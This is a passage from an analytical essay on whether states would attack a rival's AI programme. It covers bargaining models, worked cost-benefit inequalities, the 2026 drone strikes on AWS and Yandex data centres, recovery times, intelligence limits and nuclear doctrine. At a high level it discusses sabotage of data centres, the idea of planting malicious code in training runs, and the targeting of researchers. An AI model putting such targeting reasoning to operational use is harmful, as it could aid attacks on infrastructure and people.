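*Hedging for Better Bets* (2019) gives a more hopeful account of what a declining state could learn about a rising state's aims. A rising state with hostile aims has reason to feign friendliness until it is strong. If the declining state contains it to a limited extent even while it cooperates, the rising state gains less by pretending, so its cooperation is more likely to be sincere. In the paper's model, such cooperation can dissuade the declining state from a preventive war even when power shifts a great deal. The result depends on uncertainty about whether the two states' aims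 conflict, so it is of little help if each is already convinced that the other wants to dominate it.

### The attacker's calculation

The bargaining models explain why a state might want to attack, but they do not separate the chance that the attack works from the chance that it leads to nuclear war. A simple inequality can separate them, though it is only an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any published model.

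Let *d* be the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody attacks it. Let *L*₁ be the rival's loss if that happens, and *L*₂ its loss if the leader gets AGI but no decisive advantage. The expected cost of waiting is then:

*W* = *d*·*L*₁ + (1 − *d*)·*L*₂

An attack averts this loss with probability *s*. It also brings a conventional war or some lesser conflict, with cost *C*, and it adds a probability *r* of nuclear retaliation, with cost *N*. If the attack fails, the attacker still suffers the loss it was trying to avert. Its total expected cost is therefore *C* + *r*·*N* + (1 − *s*)·*W*, compared with *W* for waiting. Attacking is better only if:

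*s*·*W* > *C* + *r*·*N*

Suppose nuclear retaliation and subjection to the leader are equally bad, so *N* and *L*₁ are both 100. Falling behind without subjection is a tenth as bad, so *L*₂ is 10. The attack has a 40% chance of working, and the harm from the conventional conflict is 5.

If the leader has no chance of a decisive advantage, the expected loss from waiting is only 10. An attack would reduce that loss by 4 on average but cause a loss of at least 5, so it isn't worthwhile even with no risk of retaliation. If the chance of a decisive advantage is 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 14.5, and an attack is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear retaliation is below 0.8%. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss from waiting is 82, and an attack is worthwhile at any risk below 27.8%.

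The rival's willingness to run nuclear risks thus depends overwhelmingly on whether it expects the leader to subjugate it. In this example, a leader that clearly cannot gain a decisive advantage has little to fear from a rational rival. The claim that such a leader faces worse incentives would need another basis, such as that the rival might misjudge the danger or that the leader might be tempted to attack a challenger.

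For an attack from ahead, *d* is the chance that the challenger will gain a decisive advantage after it catches up. This should usually be low, because the leader can keep improving its own AGI. The leader's loss of superiority is counted in *L*₂. A leader that expected to gain a decisive advantage within months might value its superiority more highly, but it would then have less reason to worry about the challenger.

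### What drives the result

The table gives the highest risk of nuclear retaliation at which an attack would still pay, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never pays | 0.8% | 27.8% |
| Attack half as likely to work (*s* = 0.2) | never pays | never pays | 11.4% |
| Attack twice as likely to work (*s* = 0.8) | 3% | 6.6% | 60.6% |
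| Conventional conflict costs twice as much (*C* = 10) | never pays | never pays | 22.8% |
| Conflict short of war (*C* = 1) | 3% | 4.8% | 31.8% |
| Falling behind is twice as bad (*L*₂ = 20) | 3% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Nuclear retaliation is five times as bad (*N* = 500) | never pays | 0.2% | 5.6% |

The "never" in the first row depends partly on the numbers chosen, because the attack would prevent a loss of 4 and cause one of 5, which is a narrow margin. Covert sabotage that led to no open conflict could be worthwhile even against a leader with no chance of a decisive advantage, provided that the risk of nuclear retaliation stayed below 3%. That limit is still far below the 27.8% in the opposite corner of the table, but it suggests that a harmless leader would be much less likely to face a missile strike than sabotage by hackers.

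When *d* is low, the result depends on how much the rival minds falling behind and how much it would lose by attacking. Those two factors hardly matter when *d* is high, and the rival's decision then depends on whether the attack would work and how bad nuclear war would be compared with subjection. If we ignore *C* and *L*₂ and treat nuclear war and subjection as equally bad, the inequality reduces to *r* < *s*·*d*, which means the attack must be more likely to prevent subjection than to cause a nuclear war.

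*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds a similar incentive for low-level attacks in a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Like the result here, Root's depends on the payoffs assigned.

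### Where the calculation could mislead

The rival will act on its own estimate of *d*. Suppose that the true chance of a decisive advantage is 20% and that an attack would carry a 10% risk of nuclear retaliation. The attack would prevent losses of 11.2 on average but cause losses of 15, so the rival should wait. If the rival comes to believe that the chance is 80%, it will expect to prevent losses of 32.8 and will attack, even if the leader's programme has not changed.

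Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and their advisers often overstate how precise their information is, which can make war more likely. This happens most when the officials who run a state's diplomacy take no part in making the estimates, or when its leaders have no combat experience. Estimates of *d* would be especially prone to this error because no state has ever had a superintelligence. A cautious analyst would report a wide range of possibilities, but a president or general secretary might heed only the most frightening ones, or dismiss the report because the range was so wide.

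The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting, which may give the rival more information. If *d* is 5% and the risk of retaliation is 0.5%, attacking now is worth 0.3 on average. Suppose the rival could wait a year, find out for certain whether the leader was going to gain a decisive advantage, and then attack with the same chance of success. Waiting would be worth 1.7, because the rival would attack only in the one case in twenty where the leader was going to gain that advantage. Even if the chance of success fell from 40% to 12%, waiting would still be slightly better.

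With *d* at 80% and a 10% risk of retaliation, the rival can tolerate much less delay. It should attack at once if its chance of success would fall below about 37% during the year. A state that already expects the worst gains little by waiting for better information, so even a small drop in its chance of success is reason to attack sooner.

A more basic objection is that a government may not be able to weigh survival against other losses, as the example does by putting nuclear war and subjection at 100 each. But states do run avoidable risks of losing their cities, as the United States did over Cuba, so they don't act as though nothing could justify such a risk. Treating either loss as infinite also leads to absurd results. If subjection were infinitely bad, the slightest chance of it would justify an attack, and if nuclear war were infinitely bad, no nuclear-armed state could ever risk resisting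 another.

A country might recover from subjection but not from nuclear war, which is a reason to put *N* well above *L*₁, as in the last row of the table. But rulers make the decision, and they may weigh their own losses differently, because they could lose power and perhaps their lives under a foreign hegemon even if most citizens did not. Powell shows that a faction in power may prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country, if winning would help it stay in office.

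The example also assumes that a failed attack leaves the attacker no worse off than if it had waited, apart from losses from the conflict itself. But the leader might respond by moving its programme underground, spending more on it, or abandoning any intention of sharing the benefits. If failure adds 10 to the attacker's losses, the expected loss from attacking rises by 6, since the attack has a 60% chance of failing. An attack could then be worthwhile only if *d* was above 19%, up from just under 3% in the original example. At *d* = 0.8, the highest acceptable risk of retaliation falls from 27.8% to 21.8%.

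Finally, *r* should include only the extra risk of nuclear war that the attack creates, because waiting may also carry some risk, for instance if the leader later tries to disarm its rival. This correction strengthens the case for attacking.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nothing in a race to AGI restrains states the way nuclear weapons do. In his model, two states compete to deploy an AGI that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend and ruins both countries. "Preemption" here means deploying AGI before the rival does, and the model does not include the option of attacking the rival's programme.

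Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of developing it, *π* the chance that it is safe, and *D* each state's loss if it is unsafe. *S* is the share of the benefits that the second state gets. Tan expects AGI to give the winner superiority in every field, including military power, so he sets *S* at about zero. The first state to deploy AGI then has an expected payoff of *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other state has an expected payoff of −(1 − *π*)*D*.

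Both expressions contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Each state prefers to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however terrible the catastrophe might be. But deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

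With *I* = 10, *D* = 100 and an even chance that the AGI is safe, the region covers AGI values from 20 to 120. If AGI is worth 60, a state that deploys it first expects to lose 30, while a state that lets its rival deploy first expects to lose 50. Both therefore race to deploy, even though each would be better off if neither did. A worse catastrophe would make the region larger.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. Here *V* is the value of successfully disarming the enemy, *I* is the cost of the strike, *π* is the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not. A state that waits survives, and Tan gives this outcome a value of about zero. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

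*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

With the same values for *I* and *D*, the prize must be worth more than 22 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, 120 at 50%, and 1,000 at 10%. As the target's second strike becomes more secure, *π* approaches zero and the threshold rises without limit. The threshold also rises with the harm a nuclear war would cause, which is how deterrence is supposed to work.

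This threshold has the same form as the upper edge of the suicide region when *S* is zero. The only difference between the two situations is that a state that waits avoids the catastrophe in the nuclear standoff but not in the AGI race, where Tan assumes that its rival will deploy anyway. Tan's result is about states that have already given up on restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts earlier, when both states can still choose whether to race, and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the risk of misalignment outweighs the advantage of going first.

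He also claims that the loser of an AGI race has no credible second strike. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same argument to say that the logic of mutually assured destruction "dissolves". But the model does not derive this conclusion. It follows from setting *S* at zero, which amounts to assuming that AGI gives the winner a decisive advantage.

If the loser keeps a working nuclear arsenal, the winner's prize is smaller and the loser's share is above zero. In the example, raising *S* to 0.25 doubles the value at which states begin to race, from 20 to 40. But the suicide region does not disappear until *S* reaches about 0.45, and the loser could hardly use nuclear weapons to secure nearly half the economic benefits of a rival's AGI.

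Tan's argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that the threat of a second strike can deter the winner from using AGI to conquer the loser. It cannot prevent an accident, and it does little to deter anyone from deploying AGI in the first place, because a threat to destroy American cities after an American laboratory switched on a new model would be hard to believe.

The risk of an accident also affects the attacker's inequality. The earlier example gave a loss of only 10 if the leader had AGI but no decisive advantage, which assumed that the AGI was safe. If the rival believes, as in Tan's example, that there is an even chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, its expected loss from waiting is at least 50. An attack with a 40% chance of preventing that loss would then be worthwhile if the risk of nuclear retaliation were below 15%, even if the leader could never disarm anyone.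 A government that believes this should fear its own programme just as much, and would have good reason to offer to stop both programmes before attacking. Tan suggests that it may instead trust its own safety precautions more than its rival's. If so, it will race faster or, if it is losing, have a stronger motive to attack.

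## What an attack could destroy, and when the attacker would know to launch it

In the last section's worked example, the attack had a 40% chance of averting the attacker's loss. The real chance depends on how much of the rival's AI programme the attacker could destroy, how quickly the rival could replace it, and whether the attacker would know when to strike.

### The parts of an AI programme

The most exposed parts of an AI programme are its data centres, the chips inside them and their power supply. A big data centre is hard to hide and slow to replace. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, will cost $30 billion and use one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, construction began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of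 the total, were due to start up about a year later, in 2026.

Chips are easier to save than buildings. Workers can unplug undamaged racks and truck them to any site with enough electricity and cooling. The owner has to replace broken chips with newly made ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced kinds.

A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are stored as a large computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A careful owner keeps copies in several places, so bombing a data centre would not destroy a finished model. An unfinished one would probably survive too, because developers save their progress regularly during training and can resume from the last saved copy.

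An attacker might also prefer to steal the weights rather than destroy them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judge that China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to. In a reply under their article, a defender of the MAIM proposal suggests that theft is arguably a form of sabotage too, since it narrows the gap between the two states.

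The methods for training models are even harder to destroy, because they exist in code, published papers and researchers' heads. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) lists frequent assassinations of leading researchers among the measures a rival might resort to. Even that would leave most of the knowledge intact, since staff at several frontier American companies know many of the same techniques.

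A strike could therefore deprive a state of computing power for a time, but it could do much less to deprive it of knowledge.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

Two wars in 2026 gave the first real evidence of how data centres fare under attack. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three "availability zones" in the UAE, each a cluster of one or more data centres, went offline. The Uptime Institute, cited in the article, describes the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

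Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the outages affected banking and payments. AWS blamed structural damage and power loss, and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company's warning that recovery would be "prolonged".

AWS services in Bahrain failed twice in March, and Iran damaged a further zone there in April, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). That put the whole Bahrain region out of service. AWS at first expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones, and that it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had left in Bahrain.

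Customers who moved in time lost much less. After the first damage in March, AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move elsewhere, and The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most did so before the second zone failed. AWS designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone, but it said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what that design could withstand.

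A small number of drone strikes thus put modern data centres out of use for more than half a year, which is longer than many people would have guessed. A leading AI laboratory would not necessarily be out of action for as long. Amazon had little reason to hurry, since most of its customers had left and Iran might strike again, but a government that believed it was in a race for AGI would spend whatever it took to rebuild. Amazon also has most of its capacity outside the Gulf, so the episode is poor evidence of how a laboratory would cope with losing its main training site. China and the United States would also have to strike across the Pacific, a much greater distance than Iran had to cover across the Gulf.

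The strikes did not stop others from building in the region either. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite intermittent fighting and a sharp rise in insurance costs. The Emirati authorities had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single site of ten square miles, but will now probably spread it across the country, and are considering air defences and underground buildings.

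### The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Ukraine's attacks in October are a closer parallel, because they targeted AI hardware inside a nuclear-armed state. On 8 October Ukrainian drones shut down the Sasovo data centre, one of five owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex said in 2021 that the site housed two of the three supercomputers on which it trains its language models, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). The next day drones partly disabled a second centre in the Kaluga region, and by the end of the weekend a third, near Vladimir, was completely offline, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026).

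In four days, Yandex lost most of its sites in whole or in part. But on 26 October it announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed, and that it had moved them to safer locations and would use them again to train models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex had an obvious interest in making this claim. By 10 November it had restored about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data, and the rest was permanently lost. Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) had warned that restoring the infrastructure could take months or years.

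If Yandex is right about its supercomputers, an attacker can shut down an AI site without destroying the chips. But Yandex's machines are small by American standards. A laboratory that lost a gigawatt site might save many of its chips but have no other site with enough power to run them.

The case is also little guide to whether a peacetime attack on a nuclear power would be safe, because Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years and Ukraine presented the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

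### How long the delay would last

Even a very destructive attack might cost a fast-growing programme less than a year. Suppose the leader's computing power doubles every year and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. Suppose also that all the chips the leader had planned to add still arrive and that it has somewhere to put them. If it had *K* units of computing power on the day of the attack, then after *t* years it will have:

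*K*·(2ᵗ − *f*)

It regains its old level when 2ᵗ = 1 + *f*, which takes log₂(1 + *f*) years. The table gives this time in months, with two variations. The growth rates are illustrative.

| Share of computing power destroyed | Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | Doubles every year, but nothing is added for the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 10 |
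| 50% | 7 | 14 | 13 |
| 75% | 10 | 19 | 16 |
| 100% | 12 | 24 | 18 |

A leader that lost half its computing power would need seven months to regain its previous level, and one that lost everything would need a year, the time its computing power takes to double. Seven months is about as far as China now trails the United States, and Delaney counts Chinese attacks as significant only if they delay American AI by at least six months. The delay relative to the leader's own plan shrinks as the programme grows. After losing half its computing power, the leader is at first a year behind plan, but only five months behind after one year and about two months behind after two.

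The delay to AI progress could be shorter. Researchers can keep improving their algorithms while they wait for new chips, and a government could take computing power away from commercial users. If the leader uses a third of its computing power for research and an attack destroys half of the total, it can keep research at full strength by cutting the amount it provides to customers by three quarters. This would fail only if the laboratory needed more chips in one place than any surviving site could hold.

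However, the first column assumes that new chips keep arriving. A wider war that cut off the factories in Taiwan could make the delay much longer. Repeated attacks could too, and an attacker that wanted to hold a rival back for years would need them. A financial analyst quoted in *Ukraine hits second major tech site* said that Yandex could shift some of its work to its other centres, but not if the strikes continued.

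The same attack would probably hurt China more than the United States. China has far fewer chips, and American export controls limit how quickly it can buy more, so the second column may be closer to its position. The United States could therefore expect to gain more time by attacking China than China could by attacking the United States, although the United States would need that time less because it would already be ahead.

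### Hundreds of targets or a few

Some strategists doubt that either country could do damage on this scale. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, argues that neither country could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland" without nuclear weapons. He first made the argument in an essay with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He thinks this alone makes the threat of such an attack hard to believe.

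The argument depends on whether the attacker would need to hit hundreds of targets. Delaney notes that computing power is currently "very centralized" and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. The MAIM defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney also thinks frontier AI projects need so much computing power in one place that states could cripple them.

The delay an attack could cause depends on how concentrated the leader's computing power is. If a leader had 200 sites of equal size and its computing power doubled every year, destroying ten sites would remove 5% of that power and set the leader back less than a month. If the ten largest sites instead held 60% of the total, destroying them would set the leader back about eight months. But if the rest were spread evenly over the other 190 sites, the attacker would have to destroy another 95 to raise the loss to 80%, and would gain only two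 more months.

Mazarr therefore seems right that neither state could wipe out the other's AI programme with conventional weapons. But if computing power is as concentrated as Delaney believes, an attacker could delay the programme by several months by hitting far fewer sites. Whether that delay would be enough depends on what the attacker planned to do with the time.

Counting sites also understates the difficulty of an attack. A campus that covers several square miles contains many buildings, and one strike may not destroy them all. The Ukrainian strike on Kaluga knocked out several modules of the data centre, but the rest survived. Ten sites could mean a hundred or more separate targets, which is closer to Mazarr's number.

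The United States has bombers and submarines that could bring conventional missiles within range of China, though Chinese air defences would inflict serious losses. China has far fewer conventional weapons that could reach the American interior, so Mazarr's argument applies more strongly to a Chinese attack on the United States than to an American attack on China.

Concentration is also partly a choice. Owners build huge campuses because they are cheaper and because chips work together best when they are close. A state that took the threat seriously could disperse its sites, bury some of them, or learn to train one model across many locations. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI infrastructure so that no single attack could cripple it. Ukraine has already begun to move digital infrastructure underground in response to Russian attacks. These measures take time and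 money, and Delaney points out that the effort might give China a chance to catch up.

### Hacking, sabotage and missiles

Delaney ranks an attacker's options by severity, from cyberattacks through covert sabotage and assassination to conventional missiles and nuclear weapons. He expects China to be much less likely to use the more severe ones. The entries below are rough judgements because no state is publicly known to have used any of these methods to cripple a leading AI programme.

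| Method | Likely delay | How visible it is | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Days or weeks, but longer if the victim stops trusting its models | Low: the victim may take it for an ordinary fault | Lowest, unless the damage spreads beyond AI |
| Covert sabotage | Weeks or months at one site | The damage is obvious but the culprit may not be | Moderate, and higher if people die |
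| Conventional missiles | Months, or more than a year if strikes continue | Immediate and unmistakable | Highest of the three |

The attack methods that are easiest to deny also tend to cause the shortest delays. The victim of a cyberattack can restore its software from a clean copy, fix the vulnerability the attacker used and carry on with the same chips. A saboteur might do more lasting harm at one site, but would have to succeed many times to hold back a programme with several large sites, and each incident would alert guards at the others.

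A cyberattack might cause more trouble by creating doubt. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The American government might then hesitate to use the model for military planning or weapons design, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous. Even if the model worked perfectly, this hesitation would help a rival that mainly feared a decisive American military advantage. Engineers would eventually find the problem or satisfy themselves that there was none, but the time they spent looking could matter in a race measured in months.

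Secrecy also carries risks, since a state might blame the wrong country for an attack, or suspect sabotage when a training run had simply failed. Wildeford and Delaney expect attacks that use AI to be hard to trace, because an attacker could imitate another country's coding style and methods.

In the most extreme attack, a nuclear explosion high above the United States would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics across the country. Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set AI back by years. But a government willing to do this would already have accepted nuclear war.

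### What an attacker could observe

An attacking government would rely on its intelligence services to tell it when to act, and they are better equipped to count missiles than to judge AI. A missile force consists of physical objects with a known purpose, and a rival has to build more of them to double its arsenal. Analysts can photograph silos and submarines, watch test flights, and estimate how far a missile will fly and how many warheads it can carry.

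Even good satellite images of a data centre cannot show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model. A laboratory could also make a large advance by improving its algorithms, without constructing anything new. Even the laboratory's own researchers may not know what a model can do until they have tested it for weeks.

Spies could fill many of these gaps. Someone inside a laboratory could report the results of internal tests, the plans for the next training run and how much of the research was being done by AI systems. Delaney doubts that American companies are secure enough to stop China from following their technical work. If he is right, Beijing may learn of a breakthrough months before the public does.

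Spies cannot reliably forecast the consequences of an AI advance. They might learn that a new model designs better chips than any human team, but not whether it will make submarines easy to find three years later. The people who receive the intelligence also have to believe it. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Mazarr adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. A government with this outlook could ignore an accurate report.

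An attacker that is ahead in AI would be better able to judge when to attack, because it has already built systems like the challenger's and knows roughly which results come before AGI and what AGI can do. A trailing state would have to interpret signs of something it had never built.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if the danger was rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that the leader begins a bid for a decisive advantage. The rival's spies detect 80% of real bids, but also raise the alarm in 20% of years without one. In 100 such years they would raise eight correct alarms and 18 false ones, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong more than two times in three. If they raised false alarms in only 5% of years without a bid, about 64% of alarms would be correct, which is much better but still weak grounds for risking nuclear war.

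### Why there is no clear line to cross

A state can recognise a nuclear attack against it, but AI progress consists of many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney compare it to slicing a salami, since the leading state could train successively larger models without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different speeds in different fields, with many of its practical benefits taking years to arrive. If so, there may never be a sudden shift of power for an attack to prevent.

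The MAIM defender proposes a more definite line. States could refuse to tolerate a rival using thousands of AI systems for fully automated AI research, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The defender argues that such an effort would probably last months, so rivals could detect and disrupt it.

This is the most promising candidate because it marks the stage at which a short lead could become a large one, but even this line would be blurred. If AI did 30% of a laboratory's research in spring, 60% in autumn and 90% the next year, a rival could argue that the line was crossed on any of those dates. The laboratory might also keep a few people involved for safety, or so it could say that the work was not fully automated.

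### Too early or too late

A government that attacked well before this stage would have little evidence that it was in danger. By the calculation above, the leader might regain its computing power within a year, probably at sites harder to find and hit.

The attacker could also wait too long. Once the leader has finished an AGI, it can store copies of the weights in many places and run them on whatever chips survive an attack. Its methods may have leaked to other laboratories or countries, so destroying one programme would no longer solve the problem. The leader may also be able to use its AI to defend itself. Mazarr argues against MAIM that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack, so the threat might encourage it to hurry.

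Between these two extremes, there could be a period in which an attack would achieve more than at any other time. Destroying chips slows human researchers but leaves them free to think, whereas a laboratory that relies on AI systems to do its research loses half its researchers when it loses half its chips. At the tenfold pace imagined earlier, each month of delay would also prevent as much progress as used to take ten months.

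The attacker would have to recognise that period in time to use it. Suppose automated research would produce a decisive lead six months after it began. If spies took two months to confirm that it had begun, and the government took another two to believe them, decide and prepare its forces, only two months would remain. A government that feared missing the chance would be tempted to act on weaker evidence, especially if it saw its rival starting to move data centres underground.

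Better security in the leading state could make this worse. Measures that keep spies from stealing the weights also keep them from learning that the leader has no dangerous project under way. Delaney suggests that a government that wanted mutual sabotage to keep the peace should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of its work. Few governments would accept that, because the same openness would let the rival copy the model, and an American president would struggle to justify leaving the country's most valuable technology easier to steal than necessary.

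## How the target could retaliate, and what the attacker has to lose

An attacker that struck the right buildings at the right moment would still face the target's response. The inequality used earlier represents that response as *C*, the losses from a conventional conflict, and *r*, the added risk of nuclear retaliation. The attacker can influence both through its choice of weapons and targets, but it can't determine either one, because the target chooses how to respond.

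### Would anyone use nuclear weapons over a data centre?

OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the American think tank CNAS has suggested such strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first. Suppose American missiles destroyed a Chinese computing campus and killed several hundred people. China could retaliate with nuclear missiles, but American submarines would survive to destroy Chinese cities, and China would have lost them over buildings it could replace in a year or two. An American president would face the same choice if China struck an American campus.

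Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon, seems to doubt large-scale nuclear threats in general. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), he told a conference in August that carrying them out could bring a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". He thought it more plausible that political leaders would refuse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think an attacker might count on this reluctance, judging that a cyberattack or conventional missile strike would lead only to a limited war because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear one. They think having non-nuclear options could therefore make an attack more likely.

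The economist Thomas Schelling answered this kind of doubt in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He accepted that a state can't credibly threaten suicide, but argued that it can credibly threaten to take a step that might lead to a nuclear war neither side wants, such as putting its forces on alert or sending ships into contested waters. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Once forces are on alert, a false alarm or a commander's mistake can start a war that no leader chose. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where two climbers are roped together and both may fall if either slips.

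Suppose the target would lose 5 units by leaving an attack unanswered and 100 in a nuclear war. It would then lose far more by launching its missiles than by doing nothing. But a step with a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war has an expected loss of only 2 units, so the target could rationally take that step if it expected to prevent further attacks by doing so. The risk also grows the longer a crisis lasts. If the risk of nuclear war is 2% each week, it is about 15% over eight weeks.

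As in Fearon's auction, the side that cares more will go further with such steps. If the state leading in AI struck a challenger, it would be fighting to keep its superiority, while the challenger would be responding to an attack on its own soil, so the challenger should be willing to run more risk. An attacker that was behind in AI and expected to be subjugated might care as much as its target. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that governments know what nuclear war looks like but have little idea how bad life would be after a rival won the AI race, which should make any attacker hesitate.

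Schelling's argument establishes that the risk is above zero, but not how large it is. Recent experience suggests that governments can keep it small. Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and Ukraine hit Yandex's inside Russia, and neither Washington nor Moscow responded with nuclear weapons. But both wars were already under way, and neither Iran nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons that its opponent might fear it would use first.

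### What the three governments have declared

American policy allows for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", but said that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on civilian infrastructure, on nuclear forces, and on the systems that control those forces or warn of an attack. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, regards this wording as unprecedented, but officials at what is now the Department of War presented it as a clarification of long-standing policy.

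The Biden administration also reserved the right to respond this way in its 2022 review, as the Arms Control Association notes. Colby told senators in March 2026 that he thought the 2018 policy was "very good" and that he planned no formal replacement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, confirmed that the policy had not changed.

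A data centre is infrastructure, but American officials have never defined how much damage would make an attack "significant" or "strategic". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* gives a debilitating cyberattack and serious damage to the power grid as examples. Losing one AI campus, with few deaths, would surely fall short of that, but losing the ten largest might not if the president believed that the country's future depended on them. Even then, the policy would permit a nuclear response but not require one.

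China, by contrast, promised in a 2019 white paper not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" (reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs*, 2026). It reaffirmed that policy in November 2025. Taken literally, the policy means that the United States could destroy every data centre in China with conventional weapons and face no nuclear reply.

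Few American planners would risk losing a city by relying on China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Katzke and Futerman note that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on the pledge. The build-up is weak evidence by itself, because a state that intends only to retaliate needs enough weapons for some to survive a first strike. A better reason for doubt is that nobody can enforce the pledge, and a leadership that feared for its survival could abandon it within hours. It is also unclear what Beijing would count as first use if American conventional missiles began destroying Chinese nuclear ones.

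Russia has been more specific. Under its 2024 policy, also in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, the president may consider nuclear use if:

- a conventional attack creates a "critical threat" to the country's sovereignty or territory;
- an adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response;
- reliable data show a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border.

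An ordinary AI data centre would not meet the first two conditions, though one that supported nuclear command could meet the second. A large missile raid could meet the third, whatever its target.

In theory, China would run a greater nuclear risk by attacking the United States than the United States would by attacking China. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because both governments would have the same overwhelming reason to avoid nuclear war and both could lose control of a crisis.

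### From one strike to a wider war

The target could most easily justify a strike on the attacker's own data centres. If the United States had attacked first, China would struggle to do this with missiles, because few of its conventional weapons can reach the American interior. It might strike American-linked sites abroad instead. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes plans to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and points out that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline.

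China could also use saboteurs. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a method that might cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The details of the method remain secret.

The exchange could stop there if both governments could tell their publics that they had responded. But they might disagree about whether the damage was equal. One American campus may hold more chips than several Chinese ones, so China could count the buildings hit while the United States counted the computing power lost.

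A target that couldn't reply in kind might turn to cyberattacks on power, ports or banks. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explores a Chinese cyber campaign against American ports. A three-day disruption could matter if the United States was trying to move troops at the time, and officials would have to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one. Hackers can limit the danger by choosing damage that they or the victim can reverse. A government can also play down an attack that kills nobody, but it can hardly play down one that cuts power to hospitals.

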